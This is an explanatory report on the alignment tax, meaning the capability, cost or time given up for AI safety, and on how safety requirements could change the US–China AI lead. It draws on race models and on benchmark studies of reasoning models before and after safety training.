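# The alignment tax and the US–China AI balance: when a safety requirement costs one side its lead

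## What an alignment tax is and what a balance-neutral commitment would be

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up in capability, money or time to make an AI system safe, compared with building a similar but unsafe one. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people operating them want. Researchers in the field worried that if this tax is large, developers who skip safety work will get ahead of those who do it. People now raise the same worry about the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading AI models. American developers might lose their lead over Chinese ones if a law or a promise slows them down, and opponents of AI regulation often make this objection. Whether they are right depends on how large the tax is, who bears it, and how far a slowdown in one country also slows the other.

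### The tax and the two ways of dealing with it

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary cites is from a 2019 talk by computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. He described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. The alignment tax is the gap between the two, or in Christiano's words, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

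The "tax" is a metaphor, and it covers more than money. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on alignment appeared, also includes extra developer time, lower performance and extra compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models). It describes two limiting cases. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so a developer must either deploy something unsafe or go without the benefits of AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is likely to fall somewhere between the two.

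The tax could also fall below that range and be negative. Wiktionary quotes a 2023 paper by Kornai and colleagues, *Safety without alignment*, which proposes a "safety dividend", arguing that greater rationality would improve both a system's abilities and its safety. A negative tax would remove the conflict between safety and competition. Even a small positive tax can matter, though. In a 2022 paper that Wiktionary also quotes, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid any tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

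Yudkowsky's earlier version of the idea was about time. In the Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar compute. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes *T* years, then:

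extra time ≥ min(0.5 × *T*, 2 years)

A one-year project would then take at least 18 months, and a six-year project at least eight years. Yudkowsky meant serial time, the time spent on steps that must happen one after another, which more staff cannot easily shorten. The careful team has to build extra parts to monitor the system and test everything for longer. It sends major decisions through human reviewers, whose pace limits the whole project, and it stops work when something unexplained happens instead of trying patches until the system runs.

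The evidence for the 50% figure is mostly analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to space probes that nobody can repair after launch, and to NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary code. These cases make it hard to believe that the extra time is zero, but they don't show how large it is, and building superintelligence is very different from adding safeguards to an existing model. The comparison holds up better than the figure, because it keeps ideas and compute equal, so any remaining difference in time is due to the care taken.

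Christiano used the term more narrowly than policy debates need. His post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) presents the talk's main diagram, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that the diagram applies the tax only to alignment, meaning giving a system the right motivation. It shows no tax on coping with AI's effects on the world, although Shah expected extra work there too. Governments and companies now also ask for filters against misuse, protection against theft and tests by outsiders. These all have costs, so the definition at the start of this section refers to a "safe" system, where Christiano referred to an aligned one.

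A safety requirement is any law, agreement or voluntary commitment that makes a developer train, test, delay or restrict a model for safety reasons. It is distinct from the alignment tax. A badly written requirement can burden a developer more than safety itself does, for instance by demanding paperwork that makes no model safer. A developer can also incur the tax without any requirement in place.

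Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax: paying it and reducing it. Paying means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, includes here both persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate so they can pay together. Reducing the tax is technical work. Researchers can improve the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can inspect, until they compete with opaque ones, or they can make the algorithms already in use easier to align.

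If only one country accepts the alignment tax, its rival can gain an advantage by using an unsafe product that avoids the tax. An agreement that both will accept the tax removes that advantage, provided that both keep to it. An alignment method with a lower tax reduces the disadvantage for any country that adopts it, and both countries can adopt it if its inventors publish it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts ordinary product development with the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). In ordinary development, safety testing at worst loses the developer its investment and some reputation. In the race, people often treat safety and capability as substitutes, and the tax as a burden on speed. The paper suggests that American and Chinese actors are choosing to minimize the tax, and gives the example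 of major AI labs shutting down their safety teams. The closures are some evidence of how much of the tax the labs were willing to accept, but they don't show how large it was, and a lab can close a team while moving its work elsewhere.

### Performance, cost and date

A developer can fall behind in different ways, which a single figure for the tax would hide. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research project AI Impacts, distinguishes three of them. It is about alignment methods, not laws, but each kind of competitiveness has a natural counterpart among safety requirements.

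| Kind of competitiveness | A system has more of it when | Safety requirement that most directly lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | it does the relevant tasks better than competing systems, or nearly as well | safety training that leaves the model worse at some tasks, or unwilling to do them |
| Cost | it costs less to build or run than its competitors | testing that the developer must pay for |
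| Date | its makers can create it sooner than competitors, or not much later | a delayed release, or a waiting period before the developer may use the model for a given purpose, such as building its successor |

The matches are loose, because safety training takes weeks and also reduces performance, and expensive testing can use up compute that would otherwise have gone into the next model. In the discussion under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo still defended keeping cost and date separate, arguing that they vary independently from one safety method to another and may even be mildly anti-correlated.

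How much each kind of loss matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo illustrated this with three scenarios, offered as illustrations and not as forecasts.

- One AI project reaches a threshold beyond which its system improves so fast that its owners gain decisive power. This is mostly a date competition. A rival project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system has double the capability at half the cost.
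- AI gradually takes over the world economy across several decades, with no one in control of most of it. Here the best combination of performance and cost wins, and the date hardly matters.
- Powerful factions maneuver against each other for almost a decade, mainly through propaganda, alliances and "cold" warfare. The quality of each faction's AI advisers decides the outcome, so this is mostly a performance competition, and cheapness counts for much less.

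The same safety method can therefore be practical in one contest and put its user at a crippling disadvantage in another. Kokotajlo's example was impact regularization, designing an AI to avoid large effects on the world. Kokotajlo judged it cheap and fairly quick to develop, and good enough for the gradual economic scenario. In the struggle between factions it would be nearly useless, because an adviser to a world leader has to have large effects to be any help.

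People who argue about the United States and China often don't say which of these contests they have in mind. Someone who fears the fast scenario will see a three-month delay as a potential disaster, while someone who expects the gradual one will consider the delay nearly irrelevant and worry more about a permanent 10% rise in running costs.

### The two sides and the lead between them

The American developers of the most capable models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main Chinese counterparts include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The leading American companies keep their strongest models on their own or their partners' computers, while several Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers work under export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

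A developer that is behind can learn from the leader by reading its papers, copying its methods, or using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A delay to the leader may therefore delay the follower too. The pass-through is the share of the leader's delay that carries over to the follower.

The lead is the number of months between the leading side reaching a level of AI capability and the other side reaching it. If an American model first reaches a level in January and a Chinese model reaches it in June, the American lead at that level is five months. The lead can differ by skill, and current estimates put the overall lead at months rather than years.

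A developer with a lead can also use that time for alignment work. According to a passage in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a post on the EA Forum, the world needs a highly safety-conscious group that can hope to reach artificial general intelligence with more than a year of lead time. Yudkowsky's reason is that alignment adds development time, so a group without time to spare would have to choose between finishing safely and finishing first. The passage adds that the group needs enough secrecy and security to avoid losing its technical lead as soon as it gains one.

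On this view, a shrinking lead can be a sign that the leader is using it well, by giving up some of it for safety. A different aim is to meet a safety requirement while keeping the lead intact. A government could reasonably hold either aim.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

When politicians or companies call a safety commitment neutral between the two countries, they may mean any of three things.

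*Equal wording* means that the text is the same for both sides, which makes a rule formally equal whatever its effects. *Equal cost* means that both sides lose the same amount of performance, money or time. *Unchanged lead* means that the gap in months is the same as it would have been without the requirement.

A law worded identically in both countries can still change the lead. Suppose that the American lead is six months and that both governments require any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute to wait three months before using or selling it. Only American developers have enough chips to cross the threshold. Chinese developers reach the same capabilities with smaller training runs and better methods, without relying on American models. American developers now reach each new level of capability three months later than they would have, while the law does not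 delay Chinese developers, so the lead falls from six months to three.

Equal costs don't guarantee an unchanged lead either. If each developer had to spend $50 million on testing, a rich company might barely notice, while a poorer one might give up a training run and fall further behind. The lead can also stay the same when costs are unequal. If the Chinese developers in the invented case did depend on distilling American models, the three-month wait could delay them by three months too. The lead would then stay at six months, even though the law bound only the Americans.

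From here on, "balance-neutral" means only that a requirement leaves the lead as it would have been without the requirement. If the lead was going to shrink from six months to four anyway, a requirement that leaves it at four is balance-neutral. A requirement that either lengthens or shortens the American lead is not. A commitment can be balance-neutral without a treaty. For example, a promise by a single American company qualifies if it doesn't delay the company, or if the company's rivals slow down by as much as it does.

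This report uses months as its unit because the usual objection to American safety rules is that China will catch up or pull ahead, which is a claim about who reaches a given capability first and by how long. Months measure date competitiveness directly, and they can also express a loss of performance as the time a developer needs to win back the lost capability. They measure cost less well, because a country can reach every level of capability first and still sell a more expensive product. That weakness would be serious in Kokotajlo's gradual scenario. Patents, numbers of researchers and the spread of AI through the economy measure other kinds of national strength, and a rule could change any of them without changing the lead.

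## Calculating what a safety requirement does to a lead

The effect of a safety requirement on the lead depends on how long it delays each country's developers. The formula below, which is this report's own simplification, combines these delays into one number and treats each country as a single developer.

### From delays to a new lead

Suppose that without the requirement the leader would reach some level of capability on date *A*, and the follower on a later date *B*. The old lead is *B* − *A*. The requirement delays the leader by *D* months, so the leader reaches that level on *A* + *D*.

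The follower can lose time in two ways. It loses *s* × *D* months because it was relying on the leader's work, where *s* is the pass-through, a number between 0 and 1. If the requirement also binds the follower, with a required delay of *F* months, the follower may still cheat, or its government may enforce the rule loosely. Let *q* be the share of *F* that the follower actually serves. It then loses another *q* × *F* months and arrives at *B* + *sD* + *qF*. Subtracting the leader's new date from the follower's gives the new lead:

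new lead = old lead − (1 − *s*) × leader's delay + *q* × follower's required delay

When the requirement binds only the leader, the last term is zero. A two-month delay then cuts a six-month lead to four months if the follower doesn't depend on the leader at all (*s* = 0), or to five if half of the delay carries over (*s* = 0.5). In general, any requirement, including a two-sided agreement, is balance-neutral (leaves the lead unchanged) only if (1 − *s*) × leader's delay equals *q* × follower's required delay.

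The formula requires a value for *s*, which can't be inferred from today's gap between the countries. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from distillation, espionage, smuggled compute and similar sources. Only some of the US-derived part contributes to *s*. Distillation does, because a developer has to wait for the American model before distilling it, but smuggled chips don't, because they work just as well while American labs are pausing. A later section reviews the evidence on how large *s* is.

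*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes the case where *s* is 0. It models two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1. If the leader stops while the follower runs at full speed, the leader loses one month of its lead for each month it is stopped. The same arithmetic applies to partial slowdowns, so a leader that runs at half speed for four months delays itself by two months.

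Adding the follower's two delays assumes that they don't overlap. Suppose that the leader's two-month delay makes a Chinese developer wait one month for an American model that it can distill, and that the agreement also requires the Chinese developer to stop training for one month. If it stops after the American model arrives, it loses two months, and a six-month American lead stays at six. If it stops while it is waiting, it loses only one month, and the lead falls to five. When the delays overlap completely, the follower's total delay is the larger of *s* × *D* and *q* × *F*, and when they overlap partly, it is between that figure and their sum. An agreement that is balance-neutral when the delays are added can therefore shrink the lead if the follower chooses when to stop training.

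The formula also assumes that *s* stays constant. But a follower can copy only what the leader has already built, so it has less to copy as the lead shrinks and nothing to copy if it catches up. The formula is therefore more reliable for delays that are short compared with the lead.

### Turning extra compute into months

Many safety measures use compute, and the amount is given as a percentage. That percentage has to be converted into a delay before it can be used in the lead formula.

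Suppose that the compute available to a developer multiplies by *G* each year. After *t* months the developer has *G*^(*t*/12) times as much as it started with. A safety measure with a 20% overhead means that it needs 1.2 times as much compute to reach the same capability, so it has to wait until its compute has grown by that factor. Setting *G*^(*t*/12) equal to 1 + overhead and solving for *t* gives:

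months = 12 × ln(1 + overhead) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 20% overhead costs 12 × 0.182 / 1.386, or about 1.6 months. A one-sided requirement of that size would cut a six-month lead to 4.4 months if *s* is 0, and to 5.2 months if *s* is 0.5.

The answer depends a good deal on the growth factor. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so a factor nearer 2.5 makes sense for anyone who expects growth in training compute to slow to the pace of chip sales.

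| Compute overhead | Delay if compute grows 2.5× a year | Delay if it grows 4× a year | Delay if it grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 1.6 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 3.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 100% | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |

For costs that fall on research, these figures are probably too high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the main scenario, compute doubles every six months and a lab at full speed gets through this period in 18 months. Halving the lab's research compute is a 100% overhead, so the simple conversion predicts a delay of six months. In Gan's model, the lab finishes after 22.1 months, a delay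 of 4.1 months.

The two answers differ because the slower lab keeps doing research while its compute grows. After six months it has as much research compute as the full-speed lab had at the start, but it has also done six months of research. Putting a 20% overhead into Gan's equation gives a delay of about one month instead of 1.6. Gan's inputs are illustrative, but the two answers will differ in any model where capability builds up from research done over time.

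Research speed also rises less than proportionally with compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that this may make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split all of their work into parallel pieces. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes a square-root relationship. Under that rule, a lab that needs 20% more compute for the same work slows down by only about 9%.

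Some of the delays and losses that a safety requirement causes can't be measured in compute. More chips don't shorten a month of review by outside testers, or the serial time that Yudkowsky had in mind. If safety training makes a model refuse some tasks, extra compute may not reverse that. The conversion also leaves out staff time and lost sales. If developers use their newest model to help build the next one, a rule against using it slows their research without adding compute overhead. Each of these effects needs a separate estimate, in months where possible.

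The conversion can also overstate the delay. A developer with spare compute, or one willing to serve fewer customers, can cover a 20% overhead immediately and finish on time, though this costs money. Better algorithms also shorten the delay, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, but the growth factors in the table don't include them.

### Why the same tax matters more when the lead is small

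A two-month delay takes a third of a six-month lead and all of a two-month lead. A developer that foresees this may cut back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known model of that response.

In the model, several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' choices don't affect the risk.

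Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then made three different assumptions about what the teams know, and for each one looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own.

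Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and *µ* is 2, so that teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

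More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Knowledge can also raise the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that, of the three conditions, the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. The order of the other two depended on enmity and on *µ*.

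The case where everyone's capability is public shows what a lead is worth. Suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety of *x*. To win, the second team has to choose a safety just below *x* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *x* − Δ to it, since that is its chance of success, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *x*. The second team gives up if *x* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*) × *x*, which works out as:

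leader's safety ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader chooses as much safety as this allows, up to 1. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3, and the chance rises to 70%. Anything that shrinks the lead therefore raises the risk.

The same reasoning applies to a law that binds only the leader. Assume enmity is still at its maximum, the lead is still 0.3, and the leader does no more than the law requires. If the law requires a safety of 0.5, the second team can win with a safety just under 0.2, so the leader loses the race and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 80%. If the law requires total safety, the second team wins with a safety just under 0.7. The leader still loses, but the chance of disaster drops to about 30%. A leader that was 0.6 ahead could have met the 0.5 requirement and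 still won. In this model, a moderate one-sided requirement does no harm to a leader with a comfortable lead, but can be worse than no requirement when the race is close.

These results assume a contest with a single prize, no luck, and fixed capabilities. This resembles Kokotajlo's scenario in which one project crosses a threshold and gains decisive power. The numbers have no units, so a lead of 0.3 doesn't correspond to a particular number of months.

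### What later models change

The element most obviously missing from *Racing to the Precipice* is luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the choice between safety and performance but give the weaker side some chance of winning. If state 1 is ahead in performance by *k*, its chance of victory is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*))

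Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. When *m* is close to 0, the race is nearly a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

A safety requirement reduces the leader's chance of winning much more when the lead is small, but only in a decisive race, where small differences in performance decide the outcome. Suppose the requirement lowers the leader's performance by 0.2 and the rival doesn't respond. In a decisive race, with *m* at 10, a lead of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 and the leader's chance of winning falls from 99% to 95%. A lead of 0.2 disappears, and the chance falls from 88% to 50%. In a race that depends mostly on luck, with *m* at 1, the chance falls by about five percentage points in both cases.

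Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding about information. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety if they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. A country's beliefs about the lead can also drive its decisions when those beliefs are badly wrong. In the paper's historical example, the missile race of the late 1950s, Soviet boasts convinced the United States that it was far behind. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

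These models fix the tax, so each added unit of safety always lowers performance by one unit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets the tax change with capability. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and a parameter *θ* sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and that *θ* is 1.5. Doubling performance then takes four times the performance compute, but keeping the system equally safe takes eight times the safety compute. If safety compute began at 20% of performance compute, it would reach 40%. With *θ* at 1 it would stay at 20%, and with a lower *θ* it would fall. An overhead measured on today's AI systems may therefore be the wrong number to use in the conversion for future ones.

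Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough compute subsidy for one developer makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because that developer can afford both to win and to be safe. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk if safety and performance conflict strongly, because helping a weaker developer catch up with a stronger one pushes both to compromise on safety.

A wider gap can be more dangerous than a close race, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how states decide when to deploy a technology that becomes safer as they learn more about it. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state that is somewhat behind will deploy one, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an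 Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioral evidence consistent with this. Participants who were behind in its idealized game showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development, though they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. People in a game are a weak guide to governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would always make Chinese developers more careful.

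*s* and *q* are hard to treat as constants because a rival can change its behavior once it sees the leader slow down. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment, and think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, both firms face a risk of disaster when capabilities run too far ahead of safety research. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, the leader slows down until the follower catches up. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down.

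Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When firms see each other's models only after a delay, one can build a larger lead before the other responds. *Racing to the Precipice* can't represent this because its teams choose only once.

Gan roughly estimates the difference between acting alone and acting together. In the main scenario, three competing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not as much. This delays them much as pass-through does, even if they copy nothing from the lab that slowed down, so an estimate of *s* based only on distillation and other copying would miss the effect.

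## Measuring what safety training and safeguards take from a model

Lost performance is the easiest part of the alignment tax to measure, because researchers can test the same model with and without a safety measure. The measure may be a filter around the model, the removal of dangerous material from its training data, or safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each is meant to remove some dangerous ability but can also reduce general ability.

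### A before-and-after test

To find the cost of safety training, researchers give a model several benchmarks (standard tests with checkable answers) in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They also send it harmful requests and count how many it answers. After the safety training they repeat both tests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the drop in ability, or zero if there is no drop:

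safety tax = max(0, ability before − ability after)

Ability here means the average score on harmless reasoning tasks. If a model improves instead, some researchers call the gain an alignment bonus.

The loss is hard to judge without knowing the safety gain. Losing five points may be worthwhile if the model stops answering nearly all harmful requests, but may not be if it still answers half of them. The measured gain also depends on whether testers check the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they can work out dangerous details there before refusing in the answer. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a version of the training that targeted only the answers left unsafe reasoning in 29% to 50% of cases, depending on the test.

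Ability scores have their own weaknesses. AIME24, a popular set of competition mathematics problems, has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Ability benchmarks also contain few harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that starts refusing these is less useful even if its mathematics score stays the same, so researchers measure this "over-refusal" separately.

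### From alignment bonuses to a loss of reasoning

The earliest measurements were encouraging for large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a prompt in place of safety training and compared models' coding results with and without it. The prompt presented the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

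In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's judgments of its outputs. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the model better at following instructions but worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced these losses by also continuing some of GPT-3's original training in predicting ordinary text. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how a single coefficient sets the strength of this extra training. Some losses remained, but people still preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

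*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) again found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models suffered what the paper calls severe alignment taxes. After alignment training, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with a few. The training also made models that had already trained on code better at programming.

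These bonuses probably don't carry over to current models. The raw models of 2021 and 2022 simply continued whatever text they received, and alignment training taught them to follow instructions, which helps on almost any test. A modern reasoning model can already follow instructions before its safety training begins, so that training can improve its scores less and lower them more.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ability a model loses in safety training. Huang and colleagues mainly studied s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model built on a Qwen model from Alibaba. They trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 examples, going through the set five times. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. SafeChain, made by other researchers, contains long chains of thought. Huang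 and colleagues tested the model's ability on AIME24, GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To test safety, they sent it 1,000 harmful questions and had a second model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
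| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's average ability by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered it by 7.1 points and left the model answering nearly a third of the harmful questions. After SafeChain, the model got only three fewer AIME24 questions right, which could be chance, but the 42.8-point drop on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is too large to be chance.

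Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, this time measuring ability only on GPQA. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 15.2 points with DirectRefusal, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3%. With SafeChain it lost 1.0 point, or two questions, but still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time. LIMO32B lost 14.6 points with DirectRefusal, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 1.2%. With SafeChain it lost 8.1 points and became no safer, giving harmful answers 30.5% of the time.

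The training itself took very little compute. On eight high-end Nvidia chips, DirectRefusal took ten minutes and SafeChain about fifteen. In Kokotajlo's terms, the loss was almost entirely in performance, with hardly any in cost or date.

The 30.9 points are only an upper limit on the alignment tax of a safety requirement. Huang and colleagues used a simplified version of what AI companies do, and no company has to use a method as crude as DirectRefusal. If a law requires a certain level of safety, the tax is whatever the developer loses with the best method that reaches that level.

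### Whether safety itself causes the loss

Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off might be unavoidable when a developer trains a model to reason first and to be safe afterward. In their experiment, reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, which supports the idea that separate stages interfere with each other. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, likewise found that later training and distillation may erode safety, and it recommends making safety an explicit goal during those stages. Two research teams, most of whose members work in China, have since tried to remove the tax, and their results help distinguish the possible causes.

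*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the safety tax to the wording of the training examples. Safety datasets usually contain text written by other models or by people, so training on them also pushes a model away from its own way of reasoning. The paper's method has the model restate each example in its own words, keeps the new version unless it is too long or drifts into commentary, and then trains the model as before.

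On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced the average ability score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded examples reduced it to 48.7%. The safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original wording and to 96.3% with the new one. On s1.1-32B, ability fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with ordinary training and to 60.1% with reworded examples. Both versions teach the model to refuse, so most of the difference in ability must come from how the examples teach it. Rewording still left a loss of eight or nine points, and it helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the ability score only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

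Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary safety data. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. In a further experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were reworded to 66.4% when all were. Both experiments appear to include the same condition, 600 examples in their original wording, but report accuracies of 16.4% and 29.0% for it, so the individual figures are rough.

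The drop in test scores may be larger than the loss of ability. After ordinary training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, the 7B model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where blind guessing would score about 10%. A model that had only forgotten facts would do no worse than guessing. This one probably refused some questions, ran out of room to finish others, or gave answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Askell and colleagues had the same kind of problem with Lambada, and it makes crude safety training look more destructive to knowledge than it is. Refused and unfinished answers are still a loss for a customer who needs an answer.

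The best result in Xie and colleagues' paper came from a lighter form of training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With reworded examples, the 7B model reached a safety score of 98.7% and its ability score rose slightly, to 59.2%. But the same light training with the original wording did not change any of the main safety scores. If training with the original wording had no effect, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rewording.

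Sun and colleagues tackled the separate stages directly, by training on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, the safety tasks push the model's parameters in one direction and the reasoning tasks push them in another. If the two pushes conflict, the method removes the part of the safety push that works against reasoning. Writing *u* for the safety push and *v* for the reasoning push:

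corrected safety push = *u* − min(0, *u*·*v*) / |*v*|² × *v*

The formula changes *u* only when the pushes conflict, which makes the product *u*·*v* negative. In a model with only two parameters, reasoning might call for a change of (0, 1) and safety for a change of (3, −1). The product is −1, so the corrected safety push is (3, 0). The correction keeps the safety change to the first parameter but drops the change to the second, which would have cancelled the change that reasoning called for.

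Sun and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, this prevents a loss of reasoning. The remaining error grows with the square of the step size. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training mixture. They tested the method on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using five benchmarks for mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Average ability before | Average ability after | LiveCodeBench (coding) before | LiveCodeBench after |
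|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94% | 47.39% | 13.25% | 13.86% |
| 7 billion | 65.50% | 64.82% | 39.76% | 33.73% |
| 14 billion | 73.35% | 73.84% | 50.00% | 51.20% |

The averages show almost no tax, and the safety gains were large. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. But the same model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a drop that small gains on other tests nearly offset in the average. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. Of these results, this one is the closest to the scale of a commercial model, but one knowledge test can't rule out a loss in coding or mathematics.

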